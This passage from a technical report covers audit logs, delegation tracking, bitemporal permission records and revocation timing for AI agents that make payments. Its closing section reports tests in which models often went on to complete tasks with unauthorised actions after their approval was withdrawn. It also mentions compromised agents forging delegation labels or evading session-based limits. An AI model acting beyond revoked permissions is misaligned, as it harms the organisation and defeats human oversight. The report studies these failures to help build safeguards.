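Permission changes are rare compared with actions, so a log of them stays small. All 86 events in dos Santos Filho's dashboard project took up about 15 kilobytes. Recording the delegation behind each action takes more space, but still not much. In *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, Mishra and Sharad (2026) found that it increased the average record from 341 to 588 bytes. At that size, a million tool calls would take up about 588 megabytes. The added delay at the gateway was under 0.3 milliseconds for 95% of calls. They measured this on a small test system and expect higher figures in production, but even ten times the storage and delay would be a weak reason not to record these details for an agent that pays invoices.

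Full model responses and repeated copies of long lists take far more space. A company with thousands of suppliers should save each version of its supplier list once and put only the version number in the decision snapshot. Replay also slows as the log grows. ActiveGraph doesn't yet save snapshots, so it replays a million-event run in full.

Personal data raises a more serious objection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can ask an organisation to erase data about them, but an append-only log is designed to prevent erasure. Exceptions include data the organisation needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with legal claims. These may cover records of a disputed payment, but they don't justify keeping every name in every log indefinitely. GDPR protects people, not companies, so in the running case it would cover the treasurer, the clerk and any supplier who is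 a sole trader.

Sharif's answer is a tombstone, an entry that replaces the erased one. It keeps the original's identifier, time, hash and place in the sequence, but not its content. This would make a replay inaccurate if the erased event had changed the agent's authority. For example, if payment B had counted against a monthly budget, the replay would omit the £7,000 and overstate what was left.

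It is better to keep personal details out of the events from the start. An event can contain the amount, the grant and a random reference number, while a separate table links that number to a name. Deleting the table row removes the name and leaves the sums intact. Kühlewind and Birkholz similarly let a permanent log hold only a hash of a conversation, while the text stays in storage the company controls.

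Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs and records a tool call's parameters only as a hash. A log of payment B would therefore omit the £7,000, and nobody could check the payment against a limit unless the company had kept the amount elsewhere. A plain hash also may not protect privacy, because someone with the supplier list could hash every supplier with every plausible amount until one matched. Mixing a secret random value into each hash, and deleting that value on request, makes such guessing impractical.

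### Ordinary logs cannot show which delegation an action used

Even a perfect history of grants doesn't show which grant an agent was using when it held more than one. An investigator needs to know this, and Mishra and Sharad prove that ordinary logs can't in general establish it.

Their example has one agent working under two delegations at the same time. The monitoring software gives each request a trace identifier, which passes to every service the request calls, so that engineers can see which call led to which. The log contains six events:

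| Event | Action | Trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Reads a file in Drive | A |
| 2 | Reads messages in Slack | B |
| 3 | Reads another file in Drive | A |
| 4 | Reads a page in Confluence | B |
| 5 | Posts a message in Slack | B |
| 6 | Writes a file in Drive | A |

Mishra and Sharad divide the events between the delegations by trace and then by tool, but the two divisions are identical because trace A contains exactly the Drive events. A better example uses two divisions that differ. Suppose delegation 1 allows the agent only to read, while delegation 2 allows it to read, post and write. If events 1 to 4 belong to delegation 1 and events 5 and 6 to delegation 2, the agent was permitted to do everything it did. If events 1, 3 and 6 belong to delegation 1 and the rest to delegation 2, the agent wrote a file under a delegation that only allowed reading. The log is the same in both cases,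 and it fits all 62 ways to divide six events between two delegations so that each has at least one.

The general proof treats logging as a function:

F(E, R_causal, attr, D, R_auth) = (E, R_causal, attr)

The left side contains everything that happened: the events E, the links showing which event led to which (R_causal), the details of each event (attr), the delegations D, and the assignment of events to delegations (R_auth). The right side contains what the log keeps, which doesn't include R_auth. Two different assignments therefore produce the same log, and no method can recover the true one from it.

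The proof assumes that no detail of an event reveals its delegation. This assumption fails if each delegation has its own credential and the log records which credential the agent used, because the investigator can then look up the delegation. An investigator can reasonably rule out divisions in which the agent exceeded its authority only if the services enforced each delegation's limits. Otherwise, the investigator is assuming that the agent stayed within its authority, which is the point in dispute. Many services check only a broad credential, as in Zhou and Zhang's example of the summary meant only for Alice.

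Mishra and Sharad also tested guesswork on simulated agents. Grouping events by trace worked far better in some workflows than in others. It recovered a median of 6% of the events in a delegation when agents worked on several tools in parallel, and 4% when agents often retried failed steps. In a third workflow it recovered everything, because each delegation happened to produce a single trace. The simulation was meant to be hard, and the paper's text and results table contradict each other about the other methods tested.

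Their remedy is for the gateway to attach a delegation identifier to each action as it happens. They set four requirements:

- Every event carries the identifier of its delegation, which stays the same for as long as the delegation lasts.
- The records keep delegations separate from traces, since one delegation can span many traces and one trace can involve several delegations.
- When an agent passes on authority, the records link the new delegation to the original, so that a search for the original finds everything done under it.
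- All tools describe actions and resources in the same terms, with "read", "write", "share" and "invoke" as the minimum.

A session identifier, which many systems already have, doesn't meet these requirements. Retries can spread one delegation over several sessions, sub-agents start their own sessions, and a plain session identifier doesn't show who delegated to whom.

The gateway has to create or check the identifier itself, because a compromised agent could otherwise label a payment with somebody else's delegation. If the gateway can't determine which delegation applies, it should record "unknown", because an empty field could also mean that there was no delegation or that the logging failed. Kühlewind and Birkholz warn that an identifier shared across services lets those services track a user's activity, and suggest giving each service a different identifier where the services don't need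 to match their records.

The identifier shows which delegation the agent used but not the delegation's terms at the time. Mishra and Sharad require fields for the person, the agent, the tool and the action, but not for a limit or policy version. An investigator would take the identifier from the action record and look up the terms in the log of permission changes.

### What current rules and drafts require

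Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and monitoring the system in use. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, and it doesn't mention grants, limits or policy versions. The Act also requires providers and users of high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, which is short for a payment dispute.

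These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates. Sharif's draft, published in August, still gives the old date of 2 August 2026. An agent that pays suppliers doesn't obviously fall into any of the listed uses, so Article 12 may never apply to the running case.

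More detailed proposals have come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. The furthest advanced is Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues' *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026). An IETF working group on software identity has adopted it and is now developing it as AIMS (draft-ietf-wimse-aims). Adoption does not mean that the IETF has approved it.

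The July version, the last before the change of name, requires companies to keep enough information to reconstruct an agent's behaviour and "authorization context" afterwards. Kasselman and colleagues set seven minimum contents for audit records:

- the agent's authenticated identifier
- the user or system it acted for, if any
- the resource or tool
- the requested action and the authorisation decision
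- the time and an identifier linking related records
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- revocations and other remedial steps, with their causes

For payment B, these fields would show that the company's agent asked to pay at 14:12:20 and that the gateway allowed it. They wouldn't show the £10,000 limit, the policy version or the grant. The list includes revocations but not the grants they end. The draft says that policies should have versions but doesn't require the audit record to include the version that applied. A company could record all seven items and still be unable to reconstruct the authorisation context the draft calls for.

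Sharif's Agent Audit Trail is an individual submission that the IETF has not adopted. The latest version, dated 19 August 2026, requires twelve fields, including a session identifier, the software version and whether the record came before or after the action. A reference to the policy behind a decision is optional. The required "trust level" field may mislead an investigator because it measures how well the system has verified the agent's identity, not what the agent may do.

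Kühlewind and Birkholz's architecture comes closest to what a reconstruction needs, but its progress has slowed. In May 2026 Kühlewind requested a session to discuss forming a working group on auditing agents. The history of *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) shows that the IETF declined the request on 6 July, but gives no reason. The IETF did hold a session that month on forming a group for agents' communication protocols, according to *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF* (2026). The architecture draft was due to expire on 19 November.

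In a reply to the announcement of the auditing proposal, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked for guidance on delegation chains in which some links use cookies, API keys or other credentials outside OAuth. Most of these drafts build on the OAuth standard, but many of the tokens that companies give their agents today fall outside it.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Identifies the delegation? | Records the limits that applied? |
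| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | Law, with duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 | Not specified | Not specified |
| AIMS (July text) | Working-group draft | No, only the user or system represented | No |
| Agent Audit Trail | Individual draft | No, only the session | Optional policy reference |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | Individual draft, auditing group declined | Yes, through the chain of delegations | Scope and expiry, plus each change |
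| Mishra and Sharad | Research proposal | Yes | No |

To reconstruct payment B, a company will have to record more than any of these texts requires. Besides the seven AIMS fields, it should record the delegation identifier, the log position of the gateway's copy, the limit the gateway applied, and the versions of the policy, the supplier list and the gateway's software.

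## Separate when a permission applied from when it was recorded

In the running case, the clerk typed the entry at 14:12:00 and gave 14:00:00 as the start of the lower limit. A reviewer can't judge payments A and B properly from a log that keeps only one of these times.

### Valid time and transaction time

Valid time is the period during which a permission applied. Transaction time is the period during which a database stored a given statement as true. A database that records both for each fact is bitemporal.

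*A Taxonomy of Time in Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985) defined valid time, when a fact is true, and transaction time, when the database records it. Earlier researchers had separated the two under differing names, but defined them less clearly. In the paper's example, a university promotes Merrie from associate to full professor on 1 December 1982, but nobody records this until 15 December. If the database keeps only valid time, a later search for her rank on 5 December returns "full professor", with no sign that the database was wrong for two weeks. If it keeps only transaction time, the search returns "associate professor", and no later correction can change that.

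A companion report, *Temporal Databases* (Snodgrass and Ahn, 1985), compares the kinds of database to personal papers. An ordinary database is like the latest payslip, showing only the current position. A drawer of old payslips shows what was recorded at each printing, mistakes included. A résumé gives the whole career as now understood, but each new version replaces the old one. A bitemporal database is like a pile of résumés, each marked with the date it was written.

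According to *Semantics of Time-Varying Information* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1996), valid time can lie in the past or the future, and users can change it freely. Transaction time can't extend into the future, and nobody can change it, because what the database held last week is already fixed. The clerk could therefore have entered the cut at 14:12:00 with a future start of 15:00:00, the start time on the form. Nothing would have needed correcting, and every later search would have returned a limit of £10,000 for both payments.

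A decision has its own valid time. Jensen and Snodgrass discuss a university promotion that needs approval from a department head, a dean and several committees, and suggest storing each approval as a separate fact. Likewise, the treasurer's signature at 14:00:00 and the lower limit from 15:00:00 are two separate facts. The clerk may have copied the time of the signature into the field for the limit's start time.

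### The running case in five rows

The table below assumes somebody entered the original limit at 09:00:00 on 3 March. The "applied" columns hold valid time and the "recorded" columns hold transaction time.

| Row | Limit | Applied from | Applied until | Recorded from | Recorded until |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | £10,000 | 3 March, 09:00 | No end | 3 March, 09:00 | 3 March, 14:12 |
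| 2 | £10,000 | 3 March, 09:00 | 3 March, 14:00 | 3 March, 14:12 | No end |
| 3 | £5,000 | 3 March, 14:00 | No end | 3 March, 14:12 | 4 March, 10:00 |
| 4 | £10,000 | 3 March, 14:00 | 3 March, 15:00 | 4 March, 10:00 | No end |
| 5 | £5,000 | 3 March, 15:00 | No end | 4 March, 10:00 | No end |

The clerk's entry closed row 1 and added rows 2 and 3. The next day's correction closed row 3 and added rows 4 and 5. Closing a row only fills in its last column, so the clerk's mistake is still in the table.

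The periods are half-open, meaning they include their start but not their end, so at exactly 15:00:00 row 5 applies, not row 4. If periods included both ends, the limits in both rows would apply to a payment at that instant. If row 4 ended at 14:59:59 instead, neither row would cover a payment made half a second later.

An investigator looks up a limit by choosing two moments, when the agent paid and when somebody is supposed to have known the limit, and finding the only row that covers both.

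| As known at | Limit for payment A (14:07:30) | Limit for payment B (14:12:20) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The moment of payment | £10,000 (row 1) | £5,000 (row 3) |
| 3 March, 18:00 | £5,000 (row 3) | £5,000 (row 3) |
| 4 March, 12:00 | £10,000 (row 4) | £10,000 (row 4) |

The investigator can also use the table to find the limit in the gateway's copy. That copy dated from 14:10:00, so the investigator looks up the limit for 14:12:20 as the table stood at 14:10:00, and finds £10,000 in row 1. This works only if the investigator knows when the gateway fetched its copy. Jensen and Snodgrass recommend that a copied fact keep its transaction time from the original database and get a second one for when it entered the new database. If a gateway stored both times, an investigator could use them to work out how old its information was.

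Another database might store the same history in different rows, such as a single row for £10,000 from 09:00 to 15:00 after the correction. Jensen and Snodgrass treat two tables as equivalent if they give the same answer for every pair of times. An investigator comparing exports from two systems should therefore check whether they give the same answers, even if their rows differ.

### Ending a permission is not the same as correcting a record

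A permission entry can change because the principal changed the permission or because the earlier entry was wrong. *TGMS* (Zhang, 2026), a graph database for AI agents, has a separate command for each case. "Retract" ends a fact's valid time (the period when it applied), and the old entry remains true for the period before that. "Correct" ends a wrong entry's transaction time (the period when the database held it as current) and records a replacement.

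Suppose the company revokes the agent's grant in June. Recording this as a retraction leaves March's payments permitted. If a member of staff instead records it as a correction, removing the grant from the start, the current record will show that the agent never had any authority, and every payment it made will look like a breach. Both changes may be plain updates in an ordinary database table, so the company should make staff state which one they mean and store the reason.

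Zhang also tested whether a language model could answer questions about corrected records. The test included only 13 such questions and was run three times. Six questions asked about the current record, and seven asked what the record had shown before a correction. With TGMS, the model answered about 90% correctly. In two other set-ups, it had only the latest data and got none right. A third set-up scored about 15%, entirely on questions about the current record. The model could have answered the six questions about the current record from the latest data, so missing history doesn't explain those failures. But the latest data no longer held the answers to the other seven. A company that asks an AI assistant about March's permissions will have the same problem if the assistant can see only today's table.

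### Writing it in SQL

SQL, the standard language for databases, has had commands for both times since its 2011 edition. Its terms are "application time" for valid time and "system time" for transaction time. PGCon's *Temporal Databases* (2019) lists other pairs of names in use: "actual" and "record" time; "stated" and "logged" time; and "effective" and "assertion" time.

```sql
CREATE TABLE agent_limit (
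  agent          VARCHAR(20) NOT NULL,
  amount         DECIMAL(12,2) NOT NULL,
  valid_from     TIMESTAMP NOT NULL,
  valid_to       TIMESTAMP NOT NULL,
  recorded_from  TIMESTAMP(6) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW START,
  recorded_to    TIMESTAMP(6) GENERATED ALWAYS AS ROW END,
  PERIOD FOR applies (valid_from, valid_to),
  PERIOD FOR SYSTEM_TIME (recorded_from, recorded_to),
  PRIMARY KEY (agent, applies WITHOUT OVERLAPS)
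) WITH SYSTEM VERSIONING;

-- The correction, entered at 10:00 on 4 March
UPDATE agent_limit
  FOR PORTION OF applies
    FROM TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03 14:00:00'
    TO   TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03 15:00:00'
  SET amount = 10000
  WHERE agent = 'payments';

-- The limit for payment A, as known at 18:00 on 3 March
SELECT amount
  FROM agent_limit
    FOR SYSTEM_TIME AS OF TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03 18:00:00'
  WHERE agent = 'payments'
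    AND applies CONTAINS TIMESTAMP '2026-03-03 14:07:30';
```

`WITHOUT OVERLAPS` stops anyone from giving the agent two limits for the same moment. `FOR PORTION OF` changes only the hour in question and splits the existing row around it, which produces rows 4 and 5. The person entering the correction supplies the valid time, and the database fills in the recorded times.

Whether this code runs depends on the database. *Comprehensive insights into bitemporal databases* (Neelamegam, Bhogal and colleagues, 2026) describes bitemporal support in IBM's DB2 and in Oracle as relatively complete, and says that MySQL and PostgreSQL rely on partial implementations or extensions. Comdb2, a database developed at Bloomberg, supports tables that track when a fact applied, when it was recorded, or both.

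PostgreSQL, which is free and widely used, has been adding valid-time features. Yıldırım Jelínek's *PostgreSQL as a temporal database* explains that version 18 introduced keys that forbid overlapping periods. These keys use PostgreSQL's range type instead of the standard's periods, so the code above would need rewriting. PostgreSQL (2026) released version 19 on 19 November. In its pre-release manual, *Updating and Deleting Temporal Data* describes changing only a chosen part of a row's history, but the project dropped several planned features during testing, so a company should check the final release notes before building on this one. For transaction time, PostgreSQL users generally need an extension or triggers, which are small programs that run whenever a row changes.

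### Which answer suits which dispute

Conduct should be judged by the view at the time. The gateway's operators should be judged on payment B by the £10,000 limit available to the gateway at 14:10:00. If a member of staff had the database open at 14:12:20 and let a £7,000 payment through, they should be judged by the £5,000 limit. The next day's discovery about the form doesn't excuse them, because they didn't know about it then.

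Such a view can easily include information that wasn't available at the time. Row 3's "recorded until" column shows that staff withdrew the row the next morning, which nobody could have known on 3 March. TGMS hides end times later than the moment chosen for the search, so later corrections don't change the result. An investigator preparing a printout for a disciplinary hearing should hide those end times too.

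The corrected view is the right one for deciding what somebody owed or whether a permission really applied. Suppose the agent's supplier has promised to refund any amount paid above the limit. Under the database's view at 14:12:20, the supplier would owe the company £2,000 for payment B, but the treasurer had not lowered the limit by then, so the refund should be nothing. The corrected view is only the best current reading of the form. If another check finds that the time on the form was 14:10:00, the supplier will owe the £2,000.

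Insurers already make this distinction. *Transaction time models in multi-state life insurance* (Buchardt, Furrer and Sandqvist, 2022) describes a customer, Jessie, who becomes disabled on 1 May. The insurer decides that the cause was unrelated to work and pays the corresponding rate. On 1 July it concludes that work was the cause after all, and settles the difference back to 1 May. The corrected decision determines how much Jessie is owed, but if an auditor asks why the June accounts used the other rate, the insurer needs a record of what it believed in June. Buchardt and colleagues note that regulators may ask about reports from years ago.

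The view from the evening of 3 March explains what people did after the agent paid but before the facts were established, even though it describes neither what anyone knew at the time of payment nor what turned out to be true. If a manager looked up payment A at 18:00, found a £5,000 limit and suspended the agent, the suspension was a reasonable mistake.

Together, the views cover every meaning of "permitted" except what the agent believed it was permitted to do. They don't settle disputes that depend on notice, such as whether a consumer had notified the bank.

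### Backdated entries that excuse a payment

If staff can enter past start times in a database, they can also use them to hide wrongdoing. Suppose the agent pays £8,000 at 16:00 on 3 March, when the limit is £5,000 on any reading of the form. The next afternoon, a manager who should have been supervising the agent enters a "correction" that changes the start time of the cut to 17:00.

If the database stores only valid time, the payment now looks permitted. Snodgrass and Ahn point out that such databases keep no record of errors that have been corrected. These databases also lose correct entries that somebody has replaced with false ones. If the database stores transaction time as well, we can see that the payment was above the limit according to the records at 16:00, and within it only according to the records a day later. The entry that makes the payment look permitted was recorded after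 the payment, and the manager can't backdate it, provided the database sets the recorded time and nobody can edit it.

A company can check for this routinely by computing each payment's verdict from the records it had when the agent paid and again from the records it has now, then listing the payments whose verdicts differ. On 4 March the list would include payment B, which changed from "not permitted" to "permitted". It would not include payment A, whose verdict changed and then changed back, so a thorough check has to recompute the verdict after every entry.

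Payment B would be on the list even though nobody did anything dishonest. The investigator can tell from the transaction time that the change was late, but needs the treasurer's form to find out whether there was a good reason for it.

Requiring a second person to approve backdated increases, with the supporting document attached, seems better than forbidding them. A ban would have blocked the honest correction on 4 March, which raised the limit from £5,000 to £10,000 for an hour that had already passed. Jensen and Snodgrass classify databases by how far valid time may lie before or after transaction time, and a database could enforce such a bound, for instance by refusing start times more than a day old. If a manager decides only afterwards that a payment was fine, the company should record an approval given that day and leave the old limit unchanged.

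### Why one timestamp per event is not enough

Event sourcing keeps every entry, but one timestamp per event isn't enough to recover both what was on record and what applied. If the timestamp is the time of recording, replaying the log shows what was on record at the time but can't apply the correction to the previous afternoon. If it's the effective time, the clerk's entry sorts before payment A, and the replay gives a limit of £5,000 that nobody could have known about when the agent paid.

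*When Did It Happen?*, Beck's introduction for programmers, uses a customer's change of address to illustrate a question that a single stored time can't answer: "What address for Tuesday did I use on Wednesday?" Beck's solution stores with each event both the time it took effect and the time it was recorded. To answer a question about a chosen effective time and a chosen recording time, the program ignores events later than either one, then takes the remaining event with the latest effective time.

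That rule works for Beck's customer but gives the wrong limit for payment A. Using what was known on 4 March, the program should return £10,000. The corrected cut starts at 15:00:00, after the payment, so the program ignores it. The clerk's original entry starts at 14:00:00 and is still in the log, so the program uses that entry and returns £5,000. Nothing in the log marks the correction as a replacement for the clerk's entry.

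*Deterministic Temporal Reconciliation for Effective-Dated Identity Lifecycle Events* (Ubbala, 2026) covers the events that open, change and close staff accounts when people join, move or leave. These events can arrive late, twice or in the wrong order, and the personnel department may correct or cancel them. Each record therefore has two identifiers. One identifies the fact, such as "the June departure", and stays the same across every revision of that fact. The other identifies the individual message, so that a program can recognise a repeated delivery.

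```
state_at(records, moment):
    drop repeated copies of the same message
    for each fact:
        keep the revision with the highest
            (time modified, source sequence, revision number, message id)
    remove cancelled facts
    remove facts that take effect after moment
    apply the rest in order of
        (effective time, source sequence, fact id)
```

The program uses transaction time to select which revision of a fact to use, and valid time to place that fact in the history. For payment A, the clerk's entry and the correction are revisions of one fact. The program keeps the correction, which takes effect after 14:07:30, and so returns £10,000. An investigator can recover the view from the evening of 3 March by running the same program on only the records that existed by then, which returns £5,000.

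Ubbala tested the method on 250,000 synthetic account histories, which produced 1,585,589 delivered records. Each history began with a hire, followed by updates and sometimes a departure and a rehire. The test program added corrections, cancellations and repeated messages, then shuffled the deliveries to varying degrees. Ubbala compared four methods by how often they recovered the exact final state.

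| Method | Correct with no shuffling | Correct with 75% disorder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Apply records as they arrive | 74.68% | 42.35% |
| Sort by effective time | 98.67% | 85.38% |
| Sort by time modified | 76.61% | 76.61% |
| Ubbala's method | 100% | 100% |

Applying records as they arrived gave the wrong result for about a quarter of the accounts even when every record arrived in order, so a more reliable network wouldn't fix the problem. At 75% disorder, it also left 3.8% of accounts open when they should have been closed. In an investigation, that error would make it look as if an agent still had authority it had already lost.

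A second test delivered each of 2,000 histories in 20 different orders. Applying records as they arrived gave more than one answer for 99% of the accounts, so two investigators with differently ordered exports of the same log could easily disagree. Sorting by time modified always gave one answer per account, but that answer was correct for only 75.7% of them. Agreement between two reconstructions is therefore weak evidence that they are correct if both used the same faulty rule.

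Ubbala warns that the test data and the method both assume that the latest revision of a fact is the true one and that effective time determines the order of the remaining facts. The perfect score therefore shows that the program applies its rule correctly, but not that real personnel or permission systems follow that rule. The method also assumes a single authoritative source for each fact. If the treasurer and a regional manager can both set the limit, somebody must first decide whose entry counts.

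The assumption most likely to fail in a payments department is that corrections carry the original fact's identifier. If staff had entered the correction on 4 March as a new cut starting at 15:00:00, the program would have kept both cuts and returned £5,000 for payment A. Staff should therefore correct an entry by opening and revising it, and the software should make that the easiest way.

### Little evidence from large systems

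Bitemporal databases rest on ideas about forty years old, but there is little published evidence of how they perform in large organisations. Neelamegam and colleagues reviewed 54 papers from a search covering January 1995 to January 2026. They found that only a few dealt with real applications, with little testing on industrial-scale data. They also report that storage grows with every change, that a backdated change can force adjustments to many later rows, and that most designs suit stable data better than fast-changing data.

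The review may understate practical use. It acknowledges that its strict selection could have missed relevant work, and companies rarely publish papers about their internal databases. Beck credits the design in *When Did It Happen?* to the staff of Lifeware, who derived it from decades of running financial systems. This is one programmer's account, without measurements, but it suggests that the approach can survive long use.

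The doubts about scale matter most for sensor readings and market prices, which change constantly. An agent's limit may change a few times a year, and even a large company's roles and supplier lists are small by comparison. The remaining budget changes with every payment, so a company can compute it from the payment events and keep limits, roles, policies and supplier lists in bitemporal tables. Each payment event also needs both times. Otherwise a refund that the bank dates to 28 February but the company enters on 3 March could end up in the wrong month's budget.

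## Handle permissions that change while a task is running

A bitemporal table gives the limit for any moment, but an investigator still has to decide which moment's limit should have governed a payment. An agent may work on one task for hours, and its permissions can change after it starts, between a check and the payment, or while a payment waits in a queue. For payment B, the gateway ran its check at 14:12:20 but used a limit from 14:10:00.

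### Choosing when to check

A system can check an agent's authority at the start of a task, each time the agent uses a resource, or before it returns the result. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Tallam, 2026) compares these three options. An agent that moves money also needs a check at the commit point, the last moment when the system can still stop the transfer.

The table shows how each rule would treat payment B if the agent had begun its afternoon payment run at 13:45.

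| When the system checks | Main weakness | Payment B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the run | The agent keeps authority it loses during the run | Permitted, as the limit at 13:45 was £10,000 |
| Each request to pay | The permission can end before the payment leaves | Permitted by the gateway's copy, not permitted by the database |
| Commit point | The run can stop halfway | Not permitted, if the check reads the database |
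| Return of the result | The money has already gone | The check comes too late to stop it |

Checking permissions before an agent returns its result suits a research agent, because the company can withhold the report. But if an agent has already paid out £7,000, the bank won't return the money just because the agent's confirmation message failed a check.

Tallam argues that the choice is a governance decision and shouldn't be left to a software default. The choice can also determine whether a payment was permitted. If the company's policy is to apply the limit in force at the start of a run throughout that run, payment B was permitted however old the gateway's copy was. If the policy doesn't cover timing, the gateway's settings show what the gateway did but not what the company had decided.

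Surapani and colleagues point out that a token may still be valid after the agent has finished the job the token was issued for, and that a call valid as a task's first step may be invalid as its fiftieth. The token's expiry date alone therefore doesn't show whether a call was permitted. An investigator also needs to know when the task started and ended.

A company can use different rules in different cases. *Provable Authority* (2026), a proposed protocol for checking authority, sets a maximum age for each piece of evidence, depending on its source and the risk of the transaction. The payments gateway effectively has a maximum age of five minutes for everything. The company could keep that maximum for small payments and require a live reading of the limit for payments above, say, £1,000.

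An agent's permissions can also widen during a task without anyone granting more. Tallam reports two faults in a company's production AI platform, where each session should have had access to a single workspace. When the link between a session and its workspace failed, one component fell back to platform-wide access, and another still returned a success code. The problem would not have shown up in a log of success codes, so the record needs to include the scope that the system actually applied.

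### Why old permissions are more dangerous with fast agents

Programmers call the gap between a check and the action it allows a time-of-check to time-of-use gap. Access tokens create this gap because a token is a copy of a permission as it stood when the issuer created it, and a service that accepts the token without asking the issuer can't find out about a revocation. Even after the service learns of a revocation, requests already in progress may finish under the revoked credential, as *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) notes.

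Parakhin (2026), in *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, gives a simple formula for the largest number of unauthorised operations:

V = v × TTL

Here v is the agent's speed and TTL ("time to live") is how long the token lasts. With a revoked 60-second token, a person making one request a second can make at most 60 unauthorised requests, while software making 100 a second can make up to 6,000.

The gateway's copy works the same way. The clerk's entry at 14:12:00 would normally have reached the gateway three minutes later. In that time, an agent making one payment a minute could make about three under the old limit, and one making ten a second could make 1,800.

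Parakhin proposes credentials that expire after a set number of operations, n. After using them up, the agent must request a new credential, which the issuer refuses if it has revoked the permission. However fast the agent is, it can't perform more than n operations after the revocation. In a simulation of an agent performing 100 operations per time step, a credential that lasted 60 steps allowed 6,000 unauthorised operations. Broadcasting the revocation with a five-step delay allowed 500, and a credential limited to 50 operations allowed 50.

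These results follow directly from the settings, so the simulation mostly confirms the arithmetic. The operation limit's advantage disappeared with slower agents. In Parakhin's banking scenario, agents averaged 32.3 unauthorised operations with the operation limit, 29.9 with expiring tokens and 14.9 with a broadcast. A payments agent that makes ten payments a day could use a 50-operation credential for up to five days after its revocation. It would be safer to set both a time limit and an operation limit, and end the credential when it reaches either one.

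A limit on the number of operations doesn't limit their size, either. Parakhin acknowledges that a compromised agent could choose the most harmful operations within its allowance. For payments, the company should also cap the total value the agent can send before it must renew its credential.

### How Google orders permission changes and content changes

Checking the latest permissions every time can be slow in a large system, and older permissions are sometimes good enough. But suppose a manager removes a contractor from a shared document and then adds next year's salaries. A server with an outdated access list could let the contractor read them. Engineers at Google call this the "new enemy" problem.

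Google uses a system called Zanzibar to check permissions for Calendar, Drive and hundreds of other services (Pang, Caceres and colleagues, *Zanzibar*, 2019). According to ByteByteGo's *How Google Manages Trillions of Authorizations with Zanzibar*, an application asks Zanzibar for a check before saving new content. Zanzibar returns a "zookie", a token containing a timestamp, which the application stores with the content. When somebody later tries to open the content, the application sends the zookie back, and Zanzibar must use permission data at least as recent as the timestamp. The contractor was removed before the salaries were added, so the check has to take the removal into account.

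A similar marker on each invoice might have stopped payment B, depending on when staff approved the invoice. If they had approved it at 14:12:10, the marker would have shown that the gateway's copy from 14:10:00 was too old, and the gateway would have fetched the £5,000 limit and refused the payment. If they had approved it that morning, the 14:10:00 copy would have been recent enough and the payment would have gone through. Zanzibar's method keeps a permission check from using data older than the content, but it doesn't guarantee that the check reflects the latest revocation.

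### Permission that must last as long as the use

Traditional access control decides once, before access begins. *The UCONABC Usage Control Model* (Park and Sandhu) adds two properties, continuity and mutability. Continuity means the system keeps checking during access and can end it partway through. Mutability means using a permission can change the facts that later decisions depend on. In a payment run, continuity would let a revocation stop the remaining payments, and mutability would let each payment reduce the budget.

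Amazon Web Services (AWS) already offers rules of this kind for agents. One example in its *Authoring temporal policies* forbids any transfer that brings the total requested over five minutes to 3,000 or more, so an agent that tries three transfers of 1,000 completes two. Another allows only one transfer per approval.

An investigator has to know exactly what such a rule counts. AWS's total covers one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier, so the agent could get a fresh allowance by starting a new session. A tool's response also enters the session's history shortly after the call finishes, so the rule may not yet include it if the agent makes its next request immediately. Both payments might then be valid under the rule as it ran, even though together they exceed the limit the company thought it had set.

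### An approval must still cover the exact action

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) studies what happens when an agent acts on an earlier approval. It examines 17 security advisories about flaws the vendors had fixed in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 of them, nothing had changed since the approval, but the product did something the approval didn't cover. One Cursor dialog, for example, showed the command to approve but hid some of its arguments. In the other five, the approval remained in effect after a relevant change. OpenClaw could run a script that somebody had rewritten after the user approved it, and could carry out a queued action even though the policy had since become stricter.

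These cases show that approvals fail in real products, but not how often. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, and Santos-Grueiro selected only advisories that described this kind of failure.

The paper proposes "commit-time authorization", which requires one complete, current justification for the exact action at its commit point. A justification must meet five conditions:

- The grant is live and covers this exact action, such as paying a named supplier £7,000. A standing limit can qualify if the system derives permission for the specific payment from it.
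- The facts behind the approval, such as the supplier's bank details, are still current.
- Any required earlier steps, such as a second signature, are complete.
- The request matches what the grant allows, including the payee and the amount.
- The route to the action is still open, so nobody has cancelled the payment run.

All five must belong to the same justification. Santos-Grueiro gives the example of a support ticket that an agent tries to change. Approval 3 covers the change at version 7 of the ticket. The ticket then moves to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the new version but later revokes it. Approval 3 is still live. A system that doesn't check whether the facts belong together could combine the live status of approval 3 with the statement from approval 4 that version 8 is current, and allow the change even though no live approval covers it at version 8.

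The mistake comes from reversing the order of two logical steps:

```
Correct:   there is one justification J that meets every condition
Careless:  for every condition, there is some justification that meets it
```

Santos-Grueiro found this error only in constructed cases, not in the advisories. When assembling evidence, an investigator can make the same error by combining one invoice's approval with another invoice's bank details. Each record should therefore include the identifier of the approval it supports.

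### Agents often carry on after losing permission

Santos-Grueiro also tested whether five models would notice a change in permissions themselves. Each model worked on 18 tasks using local services, with instructions to make changes only while the approval and its conditions still held. During each task, the owner withdrew the approval or changed a fact behind it. The model either received no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how often the models completed a task by taking an unauthorised action.

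| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 of 36 | 15 of 36 | 26 of 36 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 of 36 | 10 of 36 | 32 of 36 |
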